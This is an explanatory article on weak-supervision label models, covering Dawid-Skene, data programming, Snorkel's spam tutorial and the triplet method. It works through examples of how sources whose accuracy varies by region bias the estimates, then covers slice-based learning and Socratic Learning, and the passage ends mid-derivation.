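# Labeling functions whose accuracy varies with the input: label models that estimate where each source can be trusted

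## What does a label model estimate, and what does one accuracy per source hide?

Programmatic weak supervision produces training data without asking people to label every example by hand. Practitioners instead run several cheap, noisy sources of labels over a large unlabeled dataset. A source can be a rule, a knowledge base, a crowd worker, an existing classifier, or anything else that takes an input and either votes for a label or abstains. A source written as a small program is called a labeling function. *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (Zhang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual workflow as two stages. First, a statistical model called the label model is fitted to the votes and combines them into a probability for each label. An ordinary classifier, called the end model, then learns from those probabilities.

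A label model estimates how accurate each source is without using true labels. The standard models make this manageable by giving each source one accuracy for the whole dataset. But a source may be right nearly always on one kind of input and no better than chance on another. A single accuracy averages over the two, and the estimate of that average may itself be wrong. Researchers have since built models in which accuracy depends on the input.

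### Three rules for spam comments

The introductory tutorial for Snorkel, an open-source system for this way of labeling, sorts comments under YouTube videos into spam and genuine comments. Three of its ten labeling functions give the flavour:

- a link rule votes "spam" if the comment contains "http";
- a phrase rule votes "spam" if "check" comes somewhere before "out", which catches both "check out my channel" and "check it out";
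- a length rule votes "not spam" if the comment has fewer than five words, because genuine comments are often as short as "cool video!".

Each rule abstains when the clue it looks for is absent. This lets an author use a clue that works in only one direction. For example, a link suggests spam, but plenty of spam has no link.

Coverage is the share of inputs on which a source votes. The link rule covers 11.9% of the training comments, the phrase rule 23.4% and the length rule 22.6%. When the link rule marks a comment as spam, at least one of the other nine functions votes "not spam" about two thirds of the time.

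The simplest way to settle such conflicts is a majority vote, which counts every source equally. A label model gives more weight to the sources it estimates to be more accurate. Its output for each comment is a pseudolabel, such as a 90% probability of spam, and the end model trains on these pseudolabels. The end model is needed because the label model has no evidence about a comment when every source abstains, whereas a classifier that uses the text can learn from words that no rule mentions. In the tutorial, majority vote is right on 84.0% of a small held-out set of comments with gold labels, which people assigned carefully and which are treated as true. The label model reaches 86.0%, and an end model (plain logistic regression on short word sequences) reaches 94.4%. This is a toy dataset by Snorkel's own description, so the figures illustrate the pipeline but are poor evidence of how well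 it works elsewhere.

### From clinical observers to labeling functions

The idea of estimating each source's accuracy without knowing the true labels comes from medical statistics. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) considered patient records, in which observers sometimes record facts incorrectly. Their model estimates each observer's error rates even when the patient's true response is unknown, using expectation-maximization (EM), which they described as slow but sure.

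Toloka's documentation of *DawidSkene*, a current implementation of the method, describes the two steps that EM alternates between. The first uses the latest error rates to compute the probability of each label for each item. The second uses those probabilities to re-estimate each worker's error rates. The steps repeat until the estimates settle. A worker who keeps contradicting the emerging consensus ends up with high error rates and therefore little weight.

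The full Dawid–Skene model has a table of error rates for each observer, with one column for each true label. With two labels, two numbers are enough to describe an observer, such as how often a doctor misses an illness and how often the same doctor reports one that is not there. *Interactive Weak Supervision* (2020) uses assumptions close to a simpler, "homogenous" version, in which a source is equally accurate on every class. This version needs only one number per source, its accuracy $p$, which is the probability that a vote is correct.

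*Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) applied this to programs instead of people. Crowdsourcing theory usually deals with many workers who each label a few items, whereas data programming has a small, fixed set of labeling functions that each vote on a large part of the data, and only the number of unlabeled inputs grows. The basic model has a coverage and an accuracy for each function. It fits both by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed votes most probable when summed over the two possible true labels of each input. It also assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the true label is known, one source's vote doesn't help predict another's.

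Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017), in *Snorkel*, built the whole pipeline as a system and studied when a label model improves on majority vote. They found that the benefit depends on label density, the average number of votes per input. At low density, sources seldom vote on the same input, so better weights have few conflicts to settle. At very high density, majority vote is nearly always right already, provided the sources are on average better than chance. Weights help most at densities in between. In five applications, the label model improved label accuracy over majority vote by between 0.1 points, on a chemistry task, and 7.0 points, on radiology reports. Density alone does not predict the gain, since a task on health records had the same density as the chemistry task (1.2 votes per input) and gained 2.8 points.

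### How agreement gives an accuracy

Later work replaced the iterative fitting with a short formula, which also makes it plain what the label model measures. Take two equally common classes, spam ($+1$) and not spam ($-1$), and three sources that vote on every comment. Write $Y$ for the true label and $\lambda_i$ for the vote of source $i$. The product $\lambda_i Y$ equals $+1$ when the source is right and $-1$ when it is wrong, so its average is

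$$a_i = \mathbb{E}[\lambda_i Y] = p_i - (1 - p_i) = 2p_i - 1.$$

The accuracy parameter is 1 for a source that is always right, 0 for one that guesses, and negative for one that does worse than guessing.

Since $Y$ is hidden, nobody can compute $a_i$ directly. Agreement between two sources is visible, though. The product $\lambda_1\lambda_2$ is $+1$ when the two agree and $-1$ when they differ, and because $Y^2 = 1$ it equals $(\lambda_1 Y)(\lambda_2 Y)$. Suppose that the sources are conditionally independent and that each is equally accurate on both classes. Then whether one source is right has no bearing on whether the other is, and the average of the product is the product of the averages:

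$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda_1\lambda_2] = \mathbb{E}[\lambda_1 Y]\,\mathbb{E}[\lambda_2 Y] = a_1 a_2.$$

Three sources give three such equations in three unknowns. Multiplying the two equations that contain $a_1$ and dividing by the remaining one leaves $a_1^2$, and so

$$|a_1| = \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}[\lambda_1\lambda_2]\;\mathbb{E}[\lambda_1\lambda_3]}{\mathbb{E}[\lambda_2\lambda_3]}}.$$

This is the triplet method. Suppose that sources 1 and 2 agree on 82% of comments and that each agrees with source 3 on 74%. Agreement minus disagreement is then 0.64, 0.48 and 0.48 for the three pairs. Without using any gold labels, the formula gives $a_1 = a_2 = 0.8$ and $a_3 = 0.6$, so sources 1 and 2 are right 90% of the time and source 3 is right 80% of the time.

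Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, built the label model FlyingSquid on this calculation. When there are more than three sources, they compute the accuracies from all triplets and take the mean or median. On tasks with a fairly simple structure, FlyingSquid estimated its parameters 170 times faster on average than earlier methods, with the same or better quality.

The formula leaves the sign open. If all three sources were wrong exactly as often as they are now right, every agreement would stay the same, so some outside assumption has to choose between the two readings; Fu and colleagues assume that the votes are better than random on average. (Agreement has other limits as an instrument, and they become more serious when accuracy varies.)

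Because sources can abstain, *Shoring Up the Foundations* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2022) measures each agreement only over the inputs on which both sources vote. Estimates are unstable for pairs that rarely vote together, so *Train and You'll Miss It* (2020) gives a rule for choosing partners that favours the pair of sources with the most overlap. Measuring agreement this way is also a problem for rules that can vote for only one class, like all ten in the spam tutorial, because two spam-only rules agree on every comment where both vote, however accurate they are. The worked example below therefore uses sources that can vote for either class.

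The remaining step uses Bayes' rule to turn accuracies into a pseudolabel. Each accuracy parameter converts back to a probability, $p = (a+1)/2$, and each source contributes odds of $p/(1-p)$ in favour of the label it votes for. With balanced classes, these odds multiply. If the two sources with 90% accuracy vote "spam" and the source with 80% accuracy votes "not spam", the odds on spam are $9 \times 9 / 4 \approx 20$ to 1, a probability of 95%. In this model, an abstaining source leaves the odds unchanged.

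### Why the text of the comment drops out

Nothing in that calculation refers to the comment itself. Two comments with the same pattern of votes receive the same pseudolabel, however different their texts are. This is correct only if the true label is independent of the input once the votes are known:

$$\Pr(Y \mid \lambda, x) = \Pr(Y \mid \lambda).$$

Ratner and colleagues stated the assumption in 2016 as one of the conditions of their main theorem. They explained it as the idea that the labeling functions together carry enough information to identify the class. Under these conditions, the theorem guarantees that the end model's error falls with the number of *unlabeled* inputs at the same rate as it would with the number of hand-labeled inputs in ordinary training.

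The guarantee depends heavily on that condition. An end model can learn despite label noise that is independent of the input, because such noise cancels out over many examples. But if the pseudolabels are wrong mainly on one recognisable kind of comment, the end model learns to reproduce those errors, and more unlabeled data makes it more confident in them.

Chen and colleagues call the assumption the most common one in weak supervision, and they point out that a model that makes it learns only one set of accuracies over the data. The spam tutorial gives good reason to doubt it. The tutorial first tries a rule that votes "spam" on the bare word "check". Many of the comments that this rule caught and "check out" missed were spam, but a good number were about the view count, such as one that said "I'm only checking the views". The word is therefore good evidence of spam in comments that advertise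 something and bad evidence in comments about views, and the text of a comment shows which kind it is. The tutorial then rewrites the rule, which is a sensible repair when someone happens to spot the problem.

Ratner and colleagues describe a case from their work on extracting side effects of chemicals from medical papers. One sentence described a patient whose myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease, appeared as weakness after a dose of magnesium. All 33 labeling functions abstained on it. Strictly, the assumption implies that every candidate on which all 33 abstain is equally likely to be a true side effect, yet a neural network trained on the pseudolabels identified this one correctly. One sentence is weak evidence, but the practice of training an end model also suggests that inputs contain information about the label that the votes lack. If they didn't, a classifier that reads the input could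 never do better than an ideal label model on the inputs that have votes. The jump from 86.0% to 94.4% in the spam tutorial is consistent with this, though some of it must come from comments on which no function voted.

The reason to keep the assumption of one accuracy per source is that a separate accuracy for every input would have to be estimated from a single set of votes. Chen and colleagues warn that a naive attempt to do this gives very noisy estimates. Pooling all the data gives stable estimates but hides any variation in a source's accuracy across inputs.

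### Two regions and one set of accuracies

How much can it hide? A small invented case lets one compute the answer exactly. Half of the comments stand under music videos (region A) and half under software tutorials (region B). In both regions half of the comments are spam. Three sources vote on every comment:

- source 1, a phrase rule that looks for promotional wording;
- source 2, a link rule that looks for web addresses and channel names;
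- source 3, a crowd worker.

On comments under music videos, the two rules are right 90% of the time ($a = 0.8$). Under the tutorials, viewers swap links and recommend channels in good faith, so phrases and links turn up as often in genuine comments as in spam, and both rules are no better than chance ($a = 0$). The worker is right 80% of the time everywhere ($a = 0.6$). The sources are conditionally independent within each region. Data is unlimited, so no error below comes from a small sample.

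A standard label model sees only the pooled votes. Each pooled agreement is the average of the agreements in the two regions:

$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda_1\lambda_2] = \tfrac12(0.8 \times 0.8) + \tfrac12(0 \times 0) = 0.32,$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda_1\lambda_3] = \mathbb{E}[\lambda_2\lambda_3] = \tfrac12(0.8 \times 0.6) + \tfrac12(0 \times 0.6) = 0.24.$$

The triplet formula turns these into

$$a_1 = a_2 = \sqrt{\frac{0.32 \times 0.24}{0.24}} \approx 0.57, \qquad a_3 = \sqrt{\frac{0.24 \times 0.24}{0.32}} \approx 0.42.$$

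The model estimates that each rule votes correctly 78% of the time and the worker 71%. The true averages are 70% for the rules and 80% for the worker. The model therefore ranks the worker lowest, although the worker is the most accurate source overall and the only one whose accuracy doesn't vary with the input.

The damage shows in the pseudolabels. When both rules vote against the worker, the estimated accuracies give the rules' label odds of about 5.3 to 1, a probability of 84%. Under music videos that label is in fact right 95% of the time. Under software tutorials, where the rules contribute nothing, it is right exactly when the worker is wrong, which is 20% of the time. All the possible patterns of votes look like this:

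| Pattern of votes | Share of comments in A | Share in B | Model's probability for the majority's label | Label right in A | Label right in B | Label right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 65% | 25% | 97% | 99.7% | 80% | 94% |
| Both rules against the worker | 17% | 25% | 84% | 95% | 20% | 50% |
| The worker and one rule against the other rule | 18% | 50% | 71% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

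In the middle row, the label the model gives 84% probability is right about half the time, even averaged over both regions. Replacing the estimated accuracies with the true averages would lower the 84% to 58%, so most of the overconfidence comes from the wrong estimates.

Better estimates alone would not improve the labels in this example, however. The label model always sides with the majority, which is right on 80.2% of comments (95.4% in region A and 65% in region B). No rule that looks only at the votes can beat that, because siding with the majority is the better choice for every pattern in the table, though only barely in the middle row. A model with the correct accuracies for each region would side with the majority under music videos (region A) and follow the worker under tutorials (region B). It would be right on 87.7% of comments, and the entire 7.5-point gain would come from region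 B. The worker alone is right on 80%, so pooling the three sources with the current label model adds only 0.2 points.

The case could easily be worse. Suppose that the two rules, instead of guessing at random in region B, find no promotional wording there and vote "not spam" on every comment, as English keyword lists might do on comments in Turkish. Half of the comments are spam, so the rules are still right 50% of the time. But now they also agree with each other on every comment in the region, and the pooled agreement between them jumps from 0.32 to 0.82. The same formula then rates the rules at 95% and the worker at 63%, and when the rules outvote the worker their label gets 99.6%. (Strictly, this breaks the condition that a source be equally accurate on both classes. The formula gives no warning of that.)

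### Sources that fail together

It is tempting to blame all this on the fact that the rules' accuracy varies. That is not quite right. Keep the phrase rule as it was, with 0.8 in region A and 0 in region B, but let the link rule hold steady at 0.8 in both regions and the worker at 0.6. The pooled agreements become 0.32 between the two rules, 0.24 between the phrase rule and the worker, and 0.48 between the link rule and the worker. For the phrase rule the formula gives

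$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{0.32 \times 0.24}{0.48}} = 0.4,$$

which is exactly its average over the two regions. The link rule comes out at 0.8 and the worker at 0.6, both correct.

The general expression shows why. If accuracy depends on the input $x$, and the sources are still independent of each other at each input, pooled agreement is the average of a product:

$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda_1\lambda_2] = \mathbb{E}_x[a_1(x)\,a_2(x)] = \bar a_1 \bar a_2 + \mathrm{Cov}(a_1, a_2),$$

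where $\bar a$ is a source's average and the covariance measures how far the two accuracies rise and fall together across the data. The triplet method takes the whole left side for $\bar a_1 \bar a_2$. That does no harm when one of the two sources is steady, since the covariance is then zero. In the original example the two rules collapse in the same region and the covariance is 0.16, as large as the product of the averages itself. The formula reads the surplus agreement as skill. It also marks the worker down, because the worker disagrees with two sources that now look better than they are.

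The covariance can also be negative. Suppose the phrase rule works only under music videos and the link rule only under tutorials, each with $a = 0.8$ there and 0 elsewhere. Their pooled agreement is zero, so the formula gives both rules an accuracy of $a = 0$, the same as guessing, and divides by zero for the worker. The pooled model therefore discards two sources that would be very useful together, since they complement each other perfectly.

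Even when the average accuracies are correct, the pseudolabels can have the wrong probabilities within each region. In the version where only the phrase rule varies, suppose that the phrase rule and the worker agree on a label and the link rule disagrees. The model gives their label a probability of 51%, which is accurate over the whole dataset, but the label is correct 80% of the time in region A and 31% of the time in region B. Anyone who uses the model's probability to decide which pseudolabels to keep would be misled in both regions.

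A shared weak spot breaks conditional independence. In the original example, each rule is right on 70% of comments overall. Among the comments that the phrase rule gets right, the link rule is right on 76%, because those comments come disproportionately from region A. Weak-supervision researchers knew early on that dependent sources were a danger. Ratner and colleagues describe an extreme case with ten labeling functions, five of which always vote alike and are right half the time, while the other five err independently and are right 99% of the time. A model that assumes independence estimates the accuracy of the five copies at 100% and that of the five good functions at 50%. *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (Bach, He and colleagues, 2017) presents a way to detect such dependencies from the votes alone, so that the label model can account for them.

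Modeling the dependency between the two rules solves only part of the problem. A label model that captured this dependency perfectly would lower its probability in the middle row of the table from 84% to 50%, the true overall figure. But the label would still be right 95% of the time in one region and 20% in the other, and the model would need the input to tell the regions apart, because the votes don't distinguish them.

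Snorkel's developers had a partial remedy from the start, which was to split a source into several labeling functions. Ratner and colleagues note that subsets of a knowledge base differ in accuracy and coverage. For their medical task, they therefore turned the "Causes" and "Treats" parts of a toxicology database into two labeling functions, each with its own accuracy. The same approach would work in the spam example, up to a point. If each rule is split into a music-video half and a tutorial half, the triplet formula gives the right accuracies in region A. In region B, all three agreements are zero and the formula fails, but we can reuse the worker's value of 0.6 from region A to infer that the rules' values are zero. This requires the worker to be equally good in both regions and someone to know in advance where to split the rules.

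## What do slicing functions add when people can name the difficult regions?

People often know where a rule or a classifier tends to fail. Someone who reads through a classifier's mistakes soon notices, for example, that it misses cyclists at night or mislabels questions. A slicing function turns such an observation into code. It takes an input and returns 1 if the input seems to belong to a named subset of the data, called a slice, and 0 otherwise. For the spam comments, a slicing function might return 1 whenever the video's title contains "tutorial". It would miss some tutorials and wrongly include a few parody songs, but the method that uses it allows for such errors.

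In *Slice-based Learning*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) combined slicing functions with a neural network that gives each slice some capacity of its own. (The lead author, Vincent Chen, is not the Chen of *Shoring Up the Foundations*.) Training a separate model for each slice instead would require too many resources when engineers define hundreds of slices, which Chen and colleagues report is common in industry.

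### From a named region to a prediction

The method starts from an ordinary training set in which every input $x$ has a gold label $y$. Write $m_i(x)$ for the output of slicing function $i$. In a two-class task, the network then works as follows:

1. A backbone turns the input into a vector $z$. Any network that does this will serve, such as the language model BERT for text.
2. For each slice, an indicator head reads $z$ and outputs a membership score $q_i$, which is high when the input probably belongs to the slice.
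3. For each slice, a linear map turns $z$ into a second vector $r_i$, the slice's expert representation.
4. A prediction head that all slices share reads each $r_i$ and outputs a score $p_i$ for the actual task, positive for spam and negative for not spam. Since the head is the same for every slice, whatever is peculiar to a slice has to go into $r_i$.
5. A set of attention weights $a_i$ mixes the expert representations into one vector, $z' = \sum_i a_i r_i$.
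6. A final head $h$ reads $z'$ and makes the prediction.

Chen and colleagues also add a "base slice" that contains every input, so that the parts of the network that handle a named slice only have to learn how that slice differs from the general case. They call this difference a residual, and they call the parts that handle one slice a slice-residual-attention module.

The attention weights come from

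$$a = \mathrm{Softmax}(Q + |P|),$$

where $Q$ holds the membership scores and $P$ the task scores. The absolute value of a task score measures how confident the expert is, whichever class it favours. Softmax exponentiates each sum and divides by the total, which makes the weights positive and lets them add up to 1.

Suppose that for a comment under a software tutorial, the tutorial slice has a membership score of 3 (a probability of 95%) and a task score of −2, while the base slice has scores of 4 and 0.5. Adding each membership score to the absolute value of its task score gives 5 for the tutorial slice and 4.5 for the base slice, so the tutorial expert gets 62% of the weight. For a comment under a music video, suppose the scores are −3 and 1 for the tutorial slice and 4 and 2 for the base slice. The sums are then −2 and 6, and the tutorial expert gets 0.03% of the weight.

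Because the formula adds the two scores, high confidence can make up for doubtful membership. If the tutorial expert gave the music-video comment a task score of 10 instead of 1, it would receive 73% of the weight on a comment that almost certainly lies outside its slice. Chen and colleagues consider this a strength because a good expert can still contribute when its indicator is noisy, but their ablation results are mixed. On an artificial dataset with four slices, the full formula had an overall F1 of 82.7 (F1 combines precision and recall, here on a scale of 0 to 100), compared with 79.3 for confidence alone, 78.1 for membership alone and 77.1 for equal weights. But on the fourth slice the full formula scored only 66.7, compared with 72.0 for equal weights and 78.6 for membership or confidence alone.

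Training minimises the sum of three losses:

$$\ell = \mathrm{CE}(h(z'), y) + \sum_i \mathrm{CE}(q_i, m_i) + \sum_i m_i\,\mathrm{CE}(p_i, y).$$

CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct answer. The first term trains the final prediction. The second trains each indicator head to predict its slicing function's output. The third trains each expert on the task, and the factor $m_i$ excludes inputs outside the expert's slice from this term.

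The slicing functions are used only to compute the training losses. When the trained network makes a prediction, it computes slice membership from $z$, so the slicing functions can be slow or depend on data that won't exist in deployment. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a developer of a self-driving car marks frames with bicycles by running a separate pretrained detector that may require too much computation to run in the car. The detector marks the training images once, offline, and the indicator head learns to recognise similar images. This works only to the extent that the input indicates whether an example belongs to the slice. If the spam classifier receives the comment but not the video's title, its indicator head must predict from the comment alone whether the video was a tutorial.

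### Marking a region is not rating a source

A slicing function marks a region of inputs, while a labeling function votes on the label. The slicing function's output doesn't show what label an input in that region should have or how often the phrase rule or the link rule is right there, so it doesn't estimate where a labeling function is accurate.

Snorkel's open-source library makes it easy to confuse slicing functions with labeling functions. Its class for slicing functions is a subclass of the one for labeling functions, and the inherited documentation still describes the output as a "label for data point". Chen and colleagues add to the confusion when they write that they model the accuracy of training labels through the slices' learned representations. Their network actually learns how much weight to give each slice's representation in the end model's prediction. It does not output an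 accuracy for any source, and their main experiments use gold labels, so there are no sources to rate.

Slice-based learning changes the end model and leaves the label model unchanged. Fitting a separate label model within each slice would give accuracies specific to that slice, but that is a different procedure.

In one experiment, Chen and colleagues used labeling functions both to produce pseudolabels and to indicate slices, ignoring for the second purpose which class each function voted for. They chose two weak-supervision tasks with ready-made labeling functions: Spouses, which asks whether a news article describes two people as married, and CDR, which asks whether a medical abstract describes a chemical as causing a disease. Ordinary data programming, the label-model approach of Ratner and colleagues, reached an F1 of 41.9 on Spouses and 56.4 on CDR. Training the slice-aware network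 on the pseudolabels raised F1 to 42.8 on Spouses and 57.7 on CDR, with a gain of as much as 15.9 points on a single slice.

The overall gains of 0.9 and 1.3 points are small, and Chen and colleagues don't report how much these vary over repeated runs. They attribute the improvement to the network's access to the text, which the label model lacks. But an ordinary end model also reads the text, so if the baseline included one, the gain came from the slice structure or the extra parameters, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

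More importantly, the pseudolabels keep the label model's local errors. In the two-region spam example, the label model follows the phrase rule and the link rule whenever they agree, though under tutorials both are no more accurate than chance. An expert for the tutorial slice trained on these pseudolabels would learn that promotional wording and links indicate spam there too, whereas with gold labels it could learn that they are uninformative there. Naming the region therefore lets the end model fit its labels more closely in that region, which helps only if those labels are good.

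### Results with gold labels

Chen and colleagues ran their main comparison on three tasks: judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable (CoLA), whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), and whether a video frame contains a cyclist (CyDet). For the two language tasks, they took most of the slices from a published analysis of language models' errors and wrote slicing functions to detect features such as the word "where", repeated articles, comparatives or negation. For the video task, the slices were frames in which an off-the-shelf detector found another object, such as a bus or a bench. They trained each model five times with different random seeds and compared it with the same backbone without slices.

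| Task and measure | Plain model, overall | Slice-aware model, overall | Average gain over the slices | Largest gain on one slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA, Matthews correlation × 100 | 57.8 ± 1.3 | 58.3 ± 0.7 | +2.5 | +19.0 |
| RTE, F1 | 67.0 ± 1.6 | 69.5 ± 0.8 | +4.6 | +10.9 |
| CyDet, F1 | 39.4 ± 5.4 | 40.9 ± 3.9 | +2.3 | +15.6 |

(The figures after ± are standard deviations over the five runs. Matthews correlation is a measure of agreement between predictions and labels, with 0 for guessing.)

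The results in *Slice-based Learning* support the claim that performance on the slices improved on average without hurting the overall score, which was the paper's stated aim. The abstract makes a stronger claim, of improvements of up to 19.0 F1 on slices and 4.6 F1 overall, but the 19.0 is in points of Matthews correlation and the 4.6 is the average gain over RTE's slices. Overall F1 on RTE rose by 2.5. On CoLA and CyDet, the overall gain is smaller than the spread between runs.

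The largest gains on single slices should be read with more caution. RTE has 275 test examples, so a slice with a tenth of them has about 27, and one changed answer moves its accuracy by almost 4 points. In the cyclist task, Chen and colleagues took the validation and test frames from the same clip, in alternating batches of five. Neighbouring frames look nearly alike, so the validation set is a poor safeguard against overfitting to that clip.

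Performance got worse on some slices. On CoLA, the network overfitted to sentences that end in an adverb, and on RTE, it lost less than a point on sentences with common negations.

The alternatives also did reasonably well. A mixture of experts, which trains a full model for each slice and another network to choose among them, had the largest gain on any CoLA slice (20.0 points) and scored 69.2 overall on RTE. A simpler network with hand-tuned weights for the difficult slices scored 69.4 on RTE, almost matching the slice-aware network's 69.5. On the cyclist task, however, the hand-tuned network scored 36.9, below the plain model, and the mixture of experts ran out of memory. The advantages of slice-aware attention are therefore mostly practical, since it needs no hand-tuning and added only 10% to 12% more parameters.

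Chen and colleagues also report a gain of 2.7 points on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, using the same BERT-large architecture as earlier submissions. A Stanford AI Lab post reports a gain of 4.0 points, but that figure includes the effects of labeling functions and data augmentation as well as slices. Chen and colleagues also mention improvements of up to 40 F1 points on critical slices in production systems, but call this evidence anecdotal.

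### How bad can a slicing function be?

Slicing functions are often crude. One for CoLA, as printed, checks whether the letters "or" occur anywhere in the sentence, so it also matches "for" and "word". To test how much noise the method tolerates, Chen and colleagues corrupted a slicing function on a simple dataset of points in a plane. At 40% noise, the indicator head gave low membership scores to the points wrongly included in the slice. At 80%, it gave nearly the same score to every point, and the slicing function had almost no effect on the network.

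This is only partly reassuring. The test consists of pictures of membership scores for a toy problem and doesn't measure how the noise affected predictions. The noise was also random. An indicator head can't predict random marks from the input, so at best it falls back on an average. If a slicing function is wrong in a regular way, like the one for "or", the head has a pattern to learn and would learn the wrong region.

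### More than two classes

Softmax$(Q + |P|)$ works as written only for two-class tasks. With 64 classes, each expert outputs 64 scores but each indicator still outputs one, so the network can't add them directly. The slice-aware classifier in Snorkel's library also supports only two classes. In *Learning Slice-Aware Representations with Mixture of Attentions*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2021) at Amazon Alexa proposed a method for multi-class tasks. They drop the experts' confidence and compute one set of weights from membership alone. For a second set, the network learns a prototype vector for each slice and gives more weight to the slices whose prototypes best match the backbone's vector for the input. Each set of weights produces a representation, and the network adds or multiplies the two.

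Wang and colleagues tested this on about 25,000 requests to a conversational assistant with 64 possible intents, using three slices: short requests, requests with the word "time" and requests with the word "email". The original slice-based method raised accuracy on the slices by an average of 2.0 points, and the best new variant raised it by 3.0. On CoLA, the best variant matched the original's average gain in F1 (9 points) and had a larger gain in Matthews correlation (8 points against 2). But they tried six variants, and the one with the 8-point gain had no average gain in accuracy on the intent task. Their plain CoLA model was also far weaker than the one Chen and colleagues used, with a Matthews correlation of 0.24 against 0.58. These results are weak evidence that the second set of weights is a dependable improvement.

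One of their examples shows how a learned indicator can go beyond a crude definition. The request "write sms to our friends" doesn't contain the word "email", yet both sets of weights placed it firmly in the email slice. Wang and colleagues suspect that BERT represents it much like requests about email. The slicing function alone doesn't show whether the developer meant "requests to send a message", which would make this an improvement, or only email, which would make it a mistake.

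### From training to evaluation

Slicing functions were still in use in 2025 and 2026, but in the documentation of the company that grew out of the Snorkel project, they appear mainly as a tool for evaluation. The open-source library of Ratner and colleagues still had about 37,000 downloads in a recent month. According to its front page, though, the team has turned to a commercial platform, and a recent record of the project shows no new issues or proposed code changes over a year. The latest release dates from February 2023 according to Snorkel's *Releases* page, but from February 2024 according to Safety CLI, a service that tracks vulnerabilities in software packages.

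People can still define slices by keyword on Snorkel AI's commercial platform, according to its 2026 reference page, *snorkelai.sdk.develop.Slice*. But *Using data slices*, the guide to a late-2025 version, states that slices "cannot be directly used for model training", and *User Guide v26.1* (2026) recommends them for "targeted analysis". The wider field uses the word in much the same way. *Model Slicing for Responsible AI* (Godfrey, Golab and colleagues, 2025) defines model slicing as dividing a dataset into meaningful subgroups and computing a model's performance on each.

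Vincent Chen described this use in Snorkel AI's *How data slices transform enterprise LLM evaluation* (2024). A company that runs a chatbot for an online shop might define one slice for questions about shipping and another for product information, and have experts label a set of answers to measure quality on each. Where the chatbot does badly on a slice, he suggests adding gold examples or writing more labeling functions for it. Writing new functions is more directly relevant to label models than the attention network is, because it changes the sources in the region where they fail. But it requires gold labels to find the failure and a person to write the functions.

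### Regions that nobody names

A region without a slicing function gets no indicator and no expert. Its inputs count towards the base slice and the final prediction, much as in ordinary training. Chen and colleagues built a dataset that shows how poorly ordinary training can perform on such a region. A straight line separates the two classes for over 95% of the points, but two small slices don't follow that boundary. A plain network scored 96.6 F1 overall but only 52.9 and 68.8 on the slices. With a slicing function for each, the slice-aware network scored 91.2 and 81.3 on them, and its overall score was 1.4 points higher.

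A good overall score can hide both a region where the model does poorly and damage that slice-aware training does elsewhere. Wang and colleagues point out that a 7-point gain on their slice of 122 short requests adds only 0.17 points to the score on all 5,124 test requests. A 7-point loss in an unnamed region of the same size would be just as hard to see in the overall score, and nobody would compute a separate score for that region.

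A region that people can name may still have too few examples to use. For this reason, Chen and colleagues left out questions with "why" and "how" on CoLA, and spatial expressions on RTE.

In the two-region spam example, somebody has to suspect that the tutorials are a problem before writing a slicing function for them, and the label model's probabilities don't reveal it. Hazy Research's *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino* (2022) describes a similar difficulty with photographs of vintage cars, which an image dataset probably won't label, so a developer can't easily check how a classifier does on them. It proposes searching for underperforming slices automatically.

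## Can failing regions be found without naming them or labeling data?

A search for the inputs on which a model fails usually starts from its errors, but these can't be identified without gold labels. *Socratic Learning* (Varma, He and colleagues, 2016) instead uses disagreement between the label model, which takes only the sources' votes, and the end model, which takes the input itself. It finds input features that predict where the two disagree, then lets each source's accuracy in the label model vary with those features. It is an early data-programming model with region-dependent accuracies, and it needs no hand-written slicing functions.

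Their example is a classifier that tells cars from planes. Three rules use only the captions. "Fly" and "cruise" vote for a plane, and "drive" votes for a car. The end model is a neural network that takes only the images as input. When a caption describes a car cruising down a road, the label model labels it a plane, but the network may recognise a car because the image resembles others labelled "car". Such conflicts can be predicted from whether the background contains sky, so the method passes that feature to the label model, which learns that the "cruise" rule is far more accurate when the image contains sky.

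### The loop

1. Fit an ordinary label model, with one accuracy per source, and compute a soft label $Y_G$ between −1 and 1 for every input.
2. Train the end model on these labels and let it predict a label $Y_D$, either −1 or 1, for the same inputs.
3. Compute the disagreement $\tilde Y = -Y_G Y_D$. This is 1 when the label model is certain and the end model predicts the opposite, and −1 when the label model is certain and the end model agrees.
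4. Use LASSO to predict $\tilde Y$ from a large set of binary features of the input. LASSO is linear regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients, which sets most of them to exactly zero.
5. Add the feature most closely related to the disagreement to the label model, refit the label model and retrain the end model.
6. Repeat step 5 with one more feature each time, until performance stops improving.

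The quantity in step 3 reflects both disagreement between the two models and the label model's uncertainty. If the label model gives a comment a 60% probability of spam, $Y_G$ is 0.2, and $\tilde Y$ is −0.2 when the end model also predicts spam. If the probability is 99%, $\tilde Y$ is −0.98. LASSO can therefore select a feature that marks uncertain labels, even if the two models always agree.

Step 6 needs a measure of performance. Varma and colleagues check the end model on a small development set with gold labels. When there are no gold labels, they suggest using the agreement between the label model and the end model instead. If the development set determined how many features went into the published results, those results relied on some gold labels. Agreement needs no gold labels, but it is also high when the end model reproduces the label model's mistakes.

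### How a feature changes a source's accuracy

The augmented label model gives the votes, the true labels and the selected features the joint probability

$$\frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_{x}\sum_{j}\phi_j\,\lambda_j(x)\,Y(x)\;+\;\sum_{x}\sum_{j}\sum_{i=1}^{K}W_{ij}\,x_i\,\lambda_j(x)\,Y(x)\Big).$$

The sums run over all inputs $x$ and all sources $j$. $\lambda_j(x)$ is the vote of source $j$ on input $x$, with 0 for an abstention, and $Y(x)$ is the hidden true label. The first term is the ordinary label model, where $\phi_j$ is the weight of source $j$ and a larger weight means a more accurate source. The second term covers the $K$ selected features, where $x_i$ is 1 if the input has feature $i$ and −1 if it doesn't, and $W_{ij}$ is the adjustment to source $j$ for that feature. $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

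Collecting the terms for source $j$ on a single input gives its vote the weight

$$w_j(x) = \phi_j + \sum_{i=1}^{K} W_{ij}\,x_i,$$

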